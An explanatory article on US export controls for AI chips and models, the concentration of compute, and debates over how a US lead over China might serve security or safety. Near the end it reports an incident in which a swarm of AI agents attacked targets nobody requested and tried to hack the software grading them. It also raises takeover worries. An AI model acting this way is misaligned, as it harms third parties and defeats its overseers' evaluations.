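# US export controls on AI chips and frontier models, and the choice to withhold the strongest models

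## What is restricted, and by whom

Export controls are laws that require a company to get its government's permission before sending certain goods, software or knowledge to certain foreign countries or people. The United States has long applied them to weapons and to civilian products with military uses. Since 2022 it has used them to keep the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips out of China, and in June 2026 it used them for the first time to cut off access to finished AI models. The companies that build the strongest models have also kept some of them for their own use or for customers they select. A federal rule, a company's decision, or both may therefore prevent someone from getting an advanced AI system.

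### From chip to user

The AI models discussed here are very large sets of numbers, called weights, which a computer uses to turn a prompt into an answer. To set the weights, a developer starts with arbitrary values, feeds the model enormous amounts of text and other data, and has software adjust the values slightly after each batch so that the model's predictions improve. This process is called a training run, and the processing capacity it uses is called compute. A training run for a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model among the most capable at the time, uses many thousands of specialised chips and runs for weeks or months.

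The American company Nvidia designs the best-known of these chips, AMD competes with it, and factories in Taiwan make many of them. A developer can buy chips or rent time on them in somebody else's data centre, possibly in another country. The choice hardly affects the training run, but it has mattered a good deal legally, because a company that rents can use chips that never enter its own country.

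When the training run ends, the developer has the model's weights, which are an ordinary computer file. Anyone with a copy and enough compute can run the model without the developer's help or consent. The developer normally uses the model in-house first, to test it, write code, or help with research on the next model. This is internal deployment, whether or not the model is later released. To reach outside users, the developer can sell hosted access, which lets them send prompts and receive answers over the internet while the weights stay on the developer's servers. It can also publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight.

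There are thus four things to restrict: chips, rented computing time, model weights and answers to prompts. A firm that cannot buy chips may still rent them. If it can do neither on a large scale, it can still run someone else's open-weight model, since running a model for a modest number of users takes far less compute than training one. A user without the weights can usually still pay for answers. A developer can refuse to answer certain questions, such as how to write malware, or close the user's account. Either step limits only what a rival can use, whereas denying it chips or rented time limits what it can build.

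The four also differ in how easily a supplier can withdraw them. A supplier can switch off rented time or hosted access within hours, but it cannot recall a chip it has shipped or a file that thousands of people have copied. This is one reason so much of American policy focuses on controls before shipment.

### How US export control works

The chip rules rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), part of Title 50 of the U.S. Code. It tells the President to regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers of goods, software and technology that fall under US jurisdiction. An export sends an item out of the United States, a reexport sends it from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes who has it or how it is used within a single foreign country. These terms do not cover an ordinary sale by one American to another.

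ECRA targets dual-use items, which have both civilian applications and "military, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction, or law-enforcement-related applications" (Congressional Research Service, *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips*, 2026). AI chips fit this description because the same processor can train a shopping assistant or a model for planning cyberattacks.

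Congress wrote competing aims into the Act's statement of policy, and both sides of most disputes over AI chips can find support there. Controls are meant to restrict items that would add significantly to another country's military potential, and to preserve American military superiority. But the government is to use them only as far as necessary, and only after fully considering the effect on the US economy. Congress also tied national security to American leadership in science and manufacturing, which it said requires American firms to compete in global markets. And it conceded that controls imposed by one country alone are generally less effective when the item is widely available from foreign sources.

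The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which contain the rules. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where earlier rules used "AI", because an executive order changed the official vocabulary.

**Finding out whether a licence is needed.** An exporter first checks the item against the Commerce Control List, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains. Each entry has a five-character Export Control Classification Number. According to BIS's *Classify your item*, the first digit gives the broad category, the letter gives the product group, and the last three digits identify the particular entry. The letter A marks equipment and components, D software and E technology. So 3A090, the entry for advanced AI chips, is in the electronics category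 and the equipment group, and 4A090 covers computers that contain such chips. BIS decides which chips are advanced enough partly by total processing performance (TPP), a measure of speed equal to trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Items that are subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) but match no entry are labelled EAR99. Most of these can be exported without a licence, unless the buyer, destination or intended use is forbidden.

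Next the exporter has to check who will receive the item and where. For advanced chips, the main destinations of concern are Macau and the countries in Country Group D:5, which are under a US arms embargo and include China. Since November 2023, a licence has also been required if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in one of these places, even if the chips are delivered elsewhere. A seller therefore needs a licence to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary in Europe. BIS restated this rule in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

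A licence requirement means that an export needs BIS's permission, and its severity depends on how BIS treats applications. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS is expected to refuse, and the Congressional Research Service notes that some lawyers regard this as effectively a ban. Under case-by-case review, BIS considers each application on its merits. In January 2026, BIS kept the licence requirement for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips sold to buyers in China, but moved applications from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, with conditions attached.

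**The Entity List.** BIS also restricts exports to named recipients. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes the Entity List as naming foreign persons and organisations involved, or potentially involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. Exporters need licences to send them items on the control list, and often other items too. Companies can reorganise, which weakens a list of names. In November 2020 the Chinese technology company Huawei, which was on the list, sold its Honor business to a consortium backed by the Chinese government. BIS did not list Honor, which resumed working with American suppliers.

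**Goods made abroad.** Many AI chips are made in Taiwan, so a law confined to goods made in America would miss them. US jurisdiction extends to foreign-made items in two ways. First, an item is covered if it contains more than a small, or *de minimis*, share of American material. Second, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign item is subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of specified technology or software, or if it is made in a plant that is itself such a product or has a major component that is. Chip factories rely heavily on American design software and machinery, so the second route covers a great deal. In 2020 BIS widened it to include any firm, anywhere, that used US technology, software or equipment to produce chips for Huawei. Even when an item is subject to the EAR, the exporter must still check whether the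 particular sale needs a licence.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a California company gives controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer on a work visa, it has legally exported them to India. The rule does not cover object code, the machine-readable form of a program.

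How this applies to AI models depends mostly on what counts as "technology", which the statute defines to include tangible or intangible information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) considers model weights the easiest case. BIS had already given the unpublished weights of advanced models their own entry, 4E091, in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It is far less clear that a foreigner who only uses a hosted model has received an export, because the government has not traditionally treated the use of American software over the internet as one.

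**"Is informed" letters.** Companies can stockpile while new regulations are being prepared. BIS can act sooner by sending a company a letter saying that it needs a licence for specified exports. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public rulemaking. BIS used this power on Nvidia and AMD in summer 2022, before the general chip rule followed that October. McPherson (2022), writing for the trade-law firm Barnes Richardson, called it a less well-known part of the bureau's authority. A year later, BIS told Nvidia that the next round of restrictions applied to it immediately, weeks before they were due to take effect for the rest of the industry (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'*, 2023).

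The drawback of this speed is that outsiders cannot easily tell who is under which rule, or why. In November 2022 the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2022) asked the Commerce Department how BIS chose the recipients of its letters, and why some firms seemed to have carve-outs and grace periods that others lacked. These were fair questions, since ECRA calls for a system that is "transparent, predictable, and timely." They became more pressing in 2026, when the government acted against an AI model, probably through a letter of this kind.

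### Government denial and company withholding

A licence requirement binds everyone who handles the item, including resellers abroad, and violators face penalties. In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip-design software, pleaded guilty over sales to a Chinese military university that had been on the Entity List since 2015. A developer's decision to withhold a model does not bind other developers, so a competitor may release an equally capable one a month later. The developer can also reverse its decision without anyone's permission.

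Export controls and developers' own restrictions also exclude different people. Export law applies according to destination, nationality, ownership and use, and it gives the government no direct way to keep a model from an American citizen at home. When a developer reserves a model for internal deployment, nobody outside the company can use it, including Americans. Under tiered access, where the company offers a stronger or less restricted version only to vetted users, an American hobbyist may get a weaker or more restricted model than a vetted foreign hospital or bank.

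Officials and developers can share a motive for restricting a model, such as the worry that it will help criminals break into computer networks, and either could act first. But a company can also hold a model back because it is expensive to run for the public, or because competitors might train their own models on its answers, a practice known as distillation. The government's motives are also mixed. In 2025 BIS imposed licence requirements on sales of chip-design software to China, then lifted them in July after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets to American firms, according to the Congressional Research Service. When President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, the terms included a 25% payment to the US government. A restriction is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous a chip or model is.

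Sometimes a government restriction leads a company to withhold a model more broadly than the government required. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Because Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover.

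That control on models was brief, but the chip rules became stricter in November 2026, when BIS introduced one licence requirement aimed at overseas data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies and another for advanced chips going to Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the same rule removed 4E091, the entry for model weights. BIS had never enforced that entry. As of December 2026, the control list has no entry written for the weights of a frontier model, and the strongest models are unreleased because their developers have so far decided not to release them.

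## How concentrated compute decides who can train frontier models

Restricting chips can keep a developer from building a frontier model only if the developer has no other source of compute and cannot train the model with less. Other sources are few because a handful of companies make the chips and most of those chips go to one country. It is less clear whether a developer could train the model with less compute, because researchers keep finding ways to train the same model with fewer operations.

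### The supply chain

Several companies help make every AI chip. A company such as Nvidia designs the circuits, and a factory prints them on silicon wafers with lithography machines, which project patterns of light. Other manufacturers supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to the processor very fast. A packaging plant then mounts the processor and memory side by side on a thin layer of wiring.

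Lithography is the narrowest point in the AI chip supply chain. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, Chhabra (2025) told a Senate subcommittee in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*. Chhabra is head of national security at Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and wants strict controls, but ASML's monopoly is not in dispute. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by Stanford's AI institute, HAI. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest with chips of their own design.

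Memory and packaging have limited AI chip output more than fabrication has, though they get less attention. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that four American designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) took nearly all of TSMC's advanced packaging in late 2024 and early 2025. After TSMC expanded, the shortage shifted to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM in quantity, and the four designers bought nearly everything they produced in the second half of 2025. Epoch, a research organisation whose estimates underlie most public figures on compute, expects the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers have offered double the regular price for scarce inputs, according to IFP, a Washington think tank.

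Processor wafers were easier to get than high-bandwidth memory (HBM). AI chips used only about 11% of the most advanced wafer capacity in 2024 and 2025, so a designer who wanted more could outbid the makers of phones and PCs. Designers can't get more HBM by outbidding other industries, because almost all of it already goes into AI chips. A newcomer with an excellent chip design would still have to find memory that its rivals have not booked.

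This has affected China directly. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of HBM to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, just before new US controls ended those sales. Huawei designs its own AI chips, but Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the company's 2026 output at less than 4% of Nvidia's, measured in computing power.

### Countries and companies

Epoch adds up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, a unit based on the speed of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip. A million of Google's seventh-generation chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents because each performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100. The unit ignores differences in memory and networking, so it is only a rough guide to what a chip can do in practice.

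Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 ended up in the United States, about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself, and the remaining 18% in all other countries combined. The estimate rests mainly on customs records, which work well because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. The American share is rising and reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but its chips are slower on average.

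*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) catalogued individual clusters, which are groups of chips wired together to work on one job, and found that about 75% of their total performance was in the United States and 15% in China. Such a catalogue misses unreported clusters, and customs records miss smuggled chips, so the Chinese share is less certain than the American one. Neither source shows who is using the chips, since a Chinese company can rent them in another country.

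Ownership of AI compute is about as concentrated among companies as its location is among countries. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch takes the sales that chip vendors report and divides them among buyers using company disclosures and analysts' estimates, so the shares for individual companies are fairly uncertain.

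OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use. They rent from these companies, including from Google, which trains competing models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates use separately from ownership, relying where it can on the electrical power that developers say they have:

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
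|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

These figures go out of date quickly. OpenAI's compute had grown about 17-fold in the preceding two years. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped enough of them to equal about 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. That is more than Epoch's central estimate of all the compute OpenAI was using nine months earlier.

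All five developers are American. Epoch AI estimates that together they probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, with OpenAI using 10–15%. Much of the rest goes to selecting advertisements and videos for Google's and Meta's users, or to serving ordinary cloud customers. The owners could use quite a lot of this capacity to train frontier models, or rent it to a new developer, if they had a reason to.

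### One training run in numbers

By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter per token. A parameter is one of the model's weights, and a token is a word or part of a word in the training text. Predicting the next token uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per parameter. Some models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, and for those models the estimate includes only the weights in use.

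Take a model with 400 billion active parameters and 40 trillion tokens of text:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) ≈ 10²⁶ operations

An H100 is rated at about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and from one another. At 40% of the rated speed, a plausible figure for a well-run cluster, the training run takes about 67 million chip-hours. Finishing it in 90 days requires about 31,000 chips.

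An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and a data centre needs roughly twice the power of its chips to cover cooling and other equipment, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. So the run needs about 43 megawatts. Renting the chips at an assumed $2 per chip-hour would cost about $130 million. Buying them at $30,000 apiece would cost about $900 million, but the owner could use them again.

The table applies the same assumptions to jobs of very different sizes. The largest is training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September 2026. It took an estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, the most of any model in the data Our World in Data published that December.

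| Job | Operations | H100s needed | Power | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapt a 32-billion-parameter model with 1 billion tokens | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 1 for six days | 1.4 kW | $270 |
| Train that model from scratch on 6 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 370 for 90 days | 0.5 MW | $1.6 million |
| The 400-billion-parameter example | 9.6 × 10²⁵ | 31,000 for 90 days | 43 MW | $130 million |
| A run the size of GPT-6 Astra's | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 300,000 for 90 days | 420 MW | $1.3 billion |

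Each job would require fewer chips if they were newer. The Astra figure is also an outsider's estimate, and about half of the notable models in the database have no figure, including many of the newest leading ones. When a developer discloses nothing, Epoch can work backwards from the hardware and how long it ran to estimate the number of operations, according to the notes to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*.

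A developer with a tenth of the chips could in principle run them ten times as long, so the 90-day example would take 900 days. But Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest runs would be about fifty times bigger by the time this one finished. Frontier developers have also been training for longer, which accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 by another Epoch AI estimate, but they cannot keep lengthening their runs indefinitely.

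### What the final run leaves out

A $130 million training run seems to be enough for some frontier models, and many companies and most governments could afford one. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it had released that year used no more than 10²⁶ operations, including reinforcement learning. A reply pointed out that the largest models could still have used more.

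Dozens of developers could pay for the final training run of a frontier model, but few train one because that run is a small part of the total cost. The 31,000 chips in the example are under 3% of what Anthropic was probably using at the end of 2025. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The rent for a 10²⁶ run is little more than 1% of that quarter's spending.

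Much of the rest goes to experiments. Before a long run, researchers train many smaller models to find out which data, settings and designs work best, because a mistake found two months into that run is very expensive. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024 went to such work rather than to the final training of released models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, on why they do this: "You want to be sure that you've algorithmically got the right thing".

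Reinforcement learning requires additional compute. The model attempts many problems, software scores the attempts, and training makes successful ones more likely. Developers also use existing models to write or clean up text for training the next one. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, a third of what training on it takes, but chips tend to run further below their rated speed during generation. A hard problem may also need many long attempts before one succeeds. The rule of six excludes all of this computation unless the tokens later go into training.

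In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training and the other half to serve around a billion users. A developer short of chips has to choose between the two, and neglecting users would reduce the revenue that helps finance its next model. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. They would therefore have trouble matching American spending even without export controls.

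The cost of entry is still rising. The largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026, or about 2% of US economic output, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that if past growth continues, the leading cluster in 2030 will have two million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need 9 gigawatts of power. Growth could slow before then, and limited power supply is one obvious reason it might.

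### Who is shut out, and what they can still do

Universities and public laboratories used to run many of the world's largest AI computers. Industry's share of the computing power in the *Trends* catalogue rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, according to the study as quoted by Human Progress. Germany, Japan and France, which have long been strong in scientific supercomputing, now have only marginal shares of AI clusters, according to Epoch AI.

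Researchers at Oxford found that only 32 countries have data centres suited to advanced AI, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Even China had only three of the world's 60 largest AI data centres in July 2026, according to Epoch's count in Liang's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026). Aditya Vashistha of Cornell University argues that countries now using AI in schools and hospitals have little say over its safety standards or the languages it supports, in an essay summarised in Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026).

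Smaller firms can rent compute, but seldom on the scale or terms available to a customer that commits billions of dollars. A university department can still afford the work in the first two rows of the table above. Adapting an open-weight model to Swahili medical records, for example, costs less than the salary of the person doing it, and training a modest model from scratch costs about as much as a mid-sized research grant. OLMo 3.1 Think, an open model with 32 billion parameters, does about as well on several benchmarks as xAI's Grok 4, which has nearly 90 times as many. Stanford HAI credits careful selection and cleaning of the training data. These benchmarks are a narrow test, since a small model can match a large one on mathematics problems while containing far less knowledge about the world. But small models are good enough for useful science, including research on how models work and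 fail.

These groups cannot find out for themselves what the next frontier model will be able to do. They have to rely on the developers' reports, use whatever access the developers grant, or wait until an open-weight model catches up. In cyber capabilities, the wait has been six to seven months, according to Epoch AI.

### Do better algorithms make compute less important?

The main objection to this argument is that the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. Researchers find better designs, cleaner data and more efficient training methods, so a model that took 10²⁶ operations one year may take a third as many the next. These gains help lower prices, though cheaper chips and competition between suppliers also contribute. The price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than that of any earlier transformative technology, according to an Epoch study described by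 Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. On this view, denying a rival chips delays it only briefly.

A simple calculation shows how much of this is right. Suppose the leader has R times the follower's compute, both fleets grow by a factor g each year, and better algorithms multiply what each operation achieves by a factor a. If the follower gets every improvement at once, it reaches the leader's present capability after

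t = log R ÷ log (g × a) years.

Suppose the leader has 10 times the follower's compute, and both increase their compute fivefold each year, in line with recent growth in frontier training runs. With no algorithmic progress, the follower is about 17 months behind. If algorithmic efficiency also triples every year for both (an assumed figure), the delay falls to about 10 months. Even a follower whose compute never grew would reach the leader's old position in about two years. Faster shared progress therefore helps followers reach the leader's earlier position sooner.

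Improvements in training do not help a follower catch up with the leader, because the leader applies the same improvements to ten times the compute. When the follower reaches the leader's current level ten months later, the leader is as far ahead as before. If the restriction is meant to keep a rival from acquiring a fixed ability, such as finding holes in ordinary software, this lead only postpones the problem. The lead is worth more if the aim is to stay stronger than the rival, for instance in defending the same software.

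The calculation also assumes that improvements spread immediately and work equally well at every scale, but often they do neither. If the leader triples its efficiency with methods it keeps secret, the follower's delay grows from 10 months to 15. If a technique doubles efficiency in small runs but quadruples it in very large ones, the gap widens even if the technique is published.

Compute also helps companies find algorithmic improvements. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper in favour of tighter chip controls, calls these improvements "both a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it". More chips allow more experiments, which lead to more improvements, and AI systems that do research will speed up this cycle. Anthropic gains if Chinese competitors get fewer chips, so its claim should not be accepted on its word alone. But Epoch's estimates of how much compute goes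 into experiments also support the claim, as does its finding that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month in autumn 2026. Cheaper AI lets a company with many chips use more AI in its own research.

The main uncertainty is how much each extra experiment contributes. If a few talented people with a few thousand chips can make most of the important discoveries, extra compute does little to speed up research, and the advantage of having more of it erodes. Anthropic's paper acknowledges that Chinese developers are only months behind in model intelligence despite having much less compute. It attributes this to talent, gaps in the controls, and distillation, but doesn't show how much each contributes.

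Among the leading companies, more compute in the final run does not reliably produce a better model. Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any model before it, yet assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, as Transformer reports. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked improvements its competitors had made. The Claude models that stayed within 10²⁶ operations used at most about a ninth of the compute estimated for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic says that some of them advanced the frontier. But by the end of 2025 each of the five leading developers was using the equivalent of more than half a million H100s, and the one with the most had only about three times as much as the one with the least. Within that group, talent and methods can easily outweigh chips. This comparison does not suggest that a developer with a few thousand H100s could have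 produced the same models.

Export controls have almost no chance of preventing China from completing a single frontier-sized training run. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, and a tenth of that, roughly China's share, would be enough for more than fifty runs of 10²⁶ operations at once. Epoch AI dates the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to February 2025 and expects about 30 by the start of 2027, based on extrapolation. Controls have a better chance of limiting how many experiments Chinese developers can run and how many users they can serve while they train.

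## What a lead over China is supposed to secure

Export controls that slow Chinese developers without stopping them are useful only if the United States does something with the extra time. That time is its lead, meaning how long China would need to match present American capability. American officials and AI companies want a lead for several reasons, which require leads of very different lengths. A few months may be enough to repair vulnerable software before an adversary can attack it, but setting the world's rules for AI would probably take years.

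### Keeping military capability from China

The usual official justification is military. Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official, told a Senate committee that AI would drive military affairs as well as economic growth, and that America must win the AI race with China. His conclusion follows only if China's armed forces will use the models Chinese companies build, if better models make those forces much more dangerous, and if chip controls delay those models long enough to matter.

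Anthropic reports that the Chinese military already buys commercial AI, including models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a mid-2025 essay against the controls, describes China's leading AI developers as civilian companies with little or no connection to the military. Both can be right, because an army can use a model whose developer never worked for it, especially if anyone can download the weights. The essay also argues that no military-linked Chinese firm would send sensitive data to a rented data centre abroad. That is plausible, but a civilian company could train a model abroad and bring the weights back to China, where the army could run them on its own machines.

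Cybersecurity gives the clearest example of what a better model adds. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and combine several into one attack. Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Even a six-month lead is valuable if defenders fix their software before China catches up. Many will not, since hospitals and water utilities often run old software for years.

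It is harder to see how a short lead would decide a war. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) asks how a marginal advantage in a frontier model becomes military domination when manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances also matter. Anthropic argues that a government can field a new AI capability in weeks. But a military with better software for drone swarms still needs the drones, which China is very good at making.

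Chip controls are also an imprecise way to deny military uses of AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the newsletter ChinaTalk in early 2025 that the controls were never really designed to stop a Chinese company from getting a few tens of thousands of chips, but he thought they could stop one from getting a million. An army needs far fewer than a million chips to run an existing model. A shortage would limit how many copies it could run, which matters for searching millions of programs for vulnerabilities or reading intercepted messages, but much less for steering a vehicle.

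The same reasoning applies to repression inside China. Anthropic argues that authoritarian governments have always depended on people to carry out surveillance and punishment, and that powerful AI may end that dependence. Watching a whole population with frontier models would take a lot of compute, but the facial recognition Anthropic cites in Xinjiang did not need frontier models.

### When a short lead might become decisive

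A much larger claim concerns recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) treats it as a spectrum. At one end, AI companies use their models to write code and optimise chips, as they have for years. At the other, models would build their successors without human help, which Rhodium considers not yet possible but perhaps close.

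A simple calculation shows why the speed of progress matters. Suppose two countries follow the same path, one L months behind the other, and capability doubles every d months. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

2^(L ÷ d).

If capability doubles every year, a leader six months ahead is 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every three months, the leader is four times as capable, and if it doubles every month, 64 times. These figures only illustrate the mechanism, because capability has no natural unit, but they show how people can regard the same six-month lead as trivial or decisive. The lead might also grow beyond six months, because the leader has better models to do its research and more chips to run them on.

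The 64-fold advantage would shrink back to 1.4-fold if progress slowed again to one doubling of capability a year. For the advantage to last, the leader would have to use it to stop the follower, or progress would have to keep accelerating. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a position strong enough to dominate the world a "decisive strategic advantage". Advocates of a lead are often vague about how a better model would put a government in that position. Anthropic writes that an overwhelming AI advantage would deter aggression, which is a more modest aim than domination.

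Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, is the best-known holder of the gradual view. According to Rhodium, he and his allies regard recursive self-improvement as another step in normal AI development. There is good reason to expect delays, because AI researchers, whether human or AI, need chips to test their ideas, and a long training run takes months however clever its designer. Factories and power stations take even longer to build. A follower can use these delays to copy what works.

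Events in 2026 have favoured the fast view, at least in the short term. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build more AI. This is an insider's account of several months, and it leaves open how long the acceleration will last. Anthropic itself seems undecided. In its May policy paper, it calls 2026 a probable "breakaway opportunity" for American AI, but rejects the image of a race with a finish line and expects an ongoing contest.

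Bauschard asks those who think the lead will be decisive why they assume the United States will still control AI powerful enough to make factories, alliances and armies secondary. Amodei takes the danger of losing control of AI seriously and bases his own case for a lead on it.

### Time for safety

In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei suggested that if the United States were two years ahead of China, it could spend six months making its own systems safe and still be eighteen months ahead. If the two countries were level, neither could risk stopping. Anyone proposing safety legislation in Washington would hear that China would jump ahead, an argument Amodei called "absolutely correct".

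A country can get ahead by moving faster or by holding its rival back. Moving faster leaves less time to be careful, so Amodei prefers to rely heavily on export controls, though he thought some acceleration would be necessary too. Anthropic adds that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only three of the 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Those tests measure how easily people can misuse a model, and are weak evidence of whether its developer could keep a much stronger one under control.

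By September 2026, Amodei was proposing to use some of the time a lead would provide. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, though not to stop training them. He cited the acceleration of AI progress and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI platform Hugging Face, and tried to hack the software grading them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

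He also explained that he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling strong ones. Now, he wrote, an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic committed to do on its own. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support where the law made agreement difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that each side could verify the other's compliance. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added an outline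 for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei also restated his position that the United States should seek cooperation with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

This plan pairs a slowdown with chip restrictions because slowing down reduces the lead. If American developers reach a critical capability a year later than they could have, while Chinese developers continue at full speed, the lead shrinks by a year, or by less if Chinese developers have been relying on American models to make progress. Amodei's extra year or two could therefore use up the entire 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes tighter controls would secure. In May 2026, Anthropic estimated the actual lead at several months or more.

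Using the formula and growth rates in the previous section, a 12-month lead takes roughly 15 times the follower's compute, and a 24-month lead takes 225 times. Anthropic cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened its restrictions, which would give it a lead of between ten and eleven months. On these assumptions, chips alone could not provide the two years in Amodei's example. The lead would be longer if growth slowed or American companies kept their methods secret.

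Even a long lead would not oblige anyone to use it to work on safety. President Trump has cited the American lead as a reason not to slow down. He accused those who wanted brakes on AI of trying to halt American progress "because we're leading China by a lot", as quoted in *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium because "we'll lose the race to China", according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. If policymakers treat both the lead and the risk of losing it as reasons to keep going, a longer lead will not change the policy.

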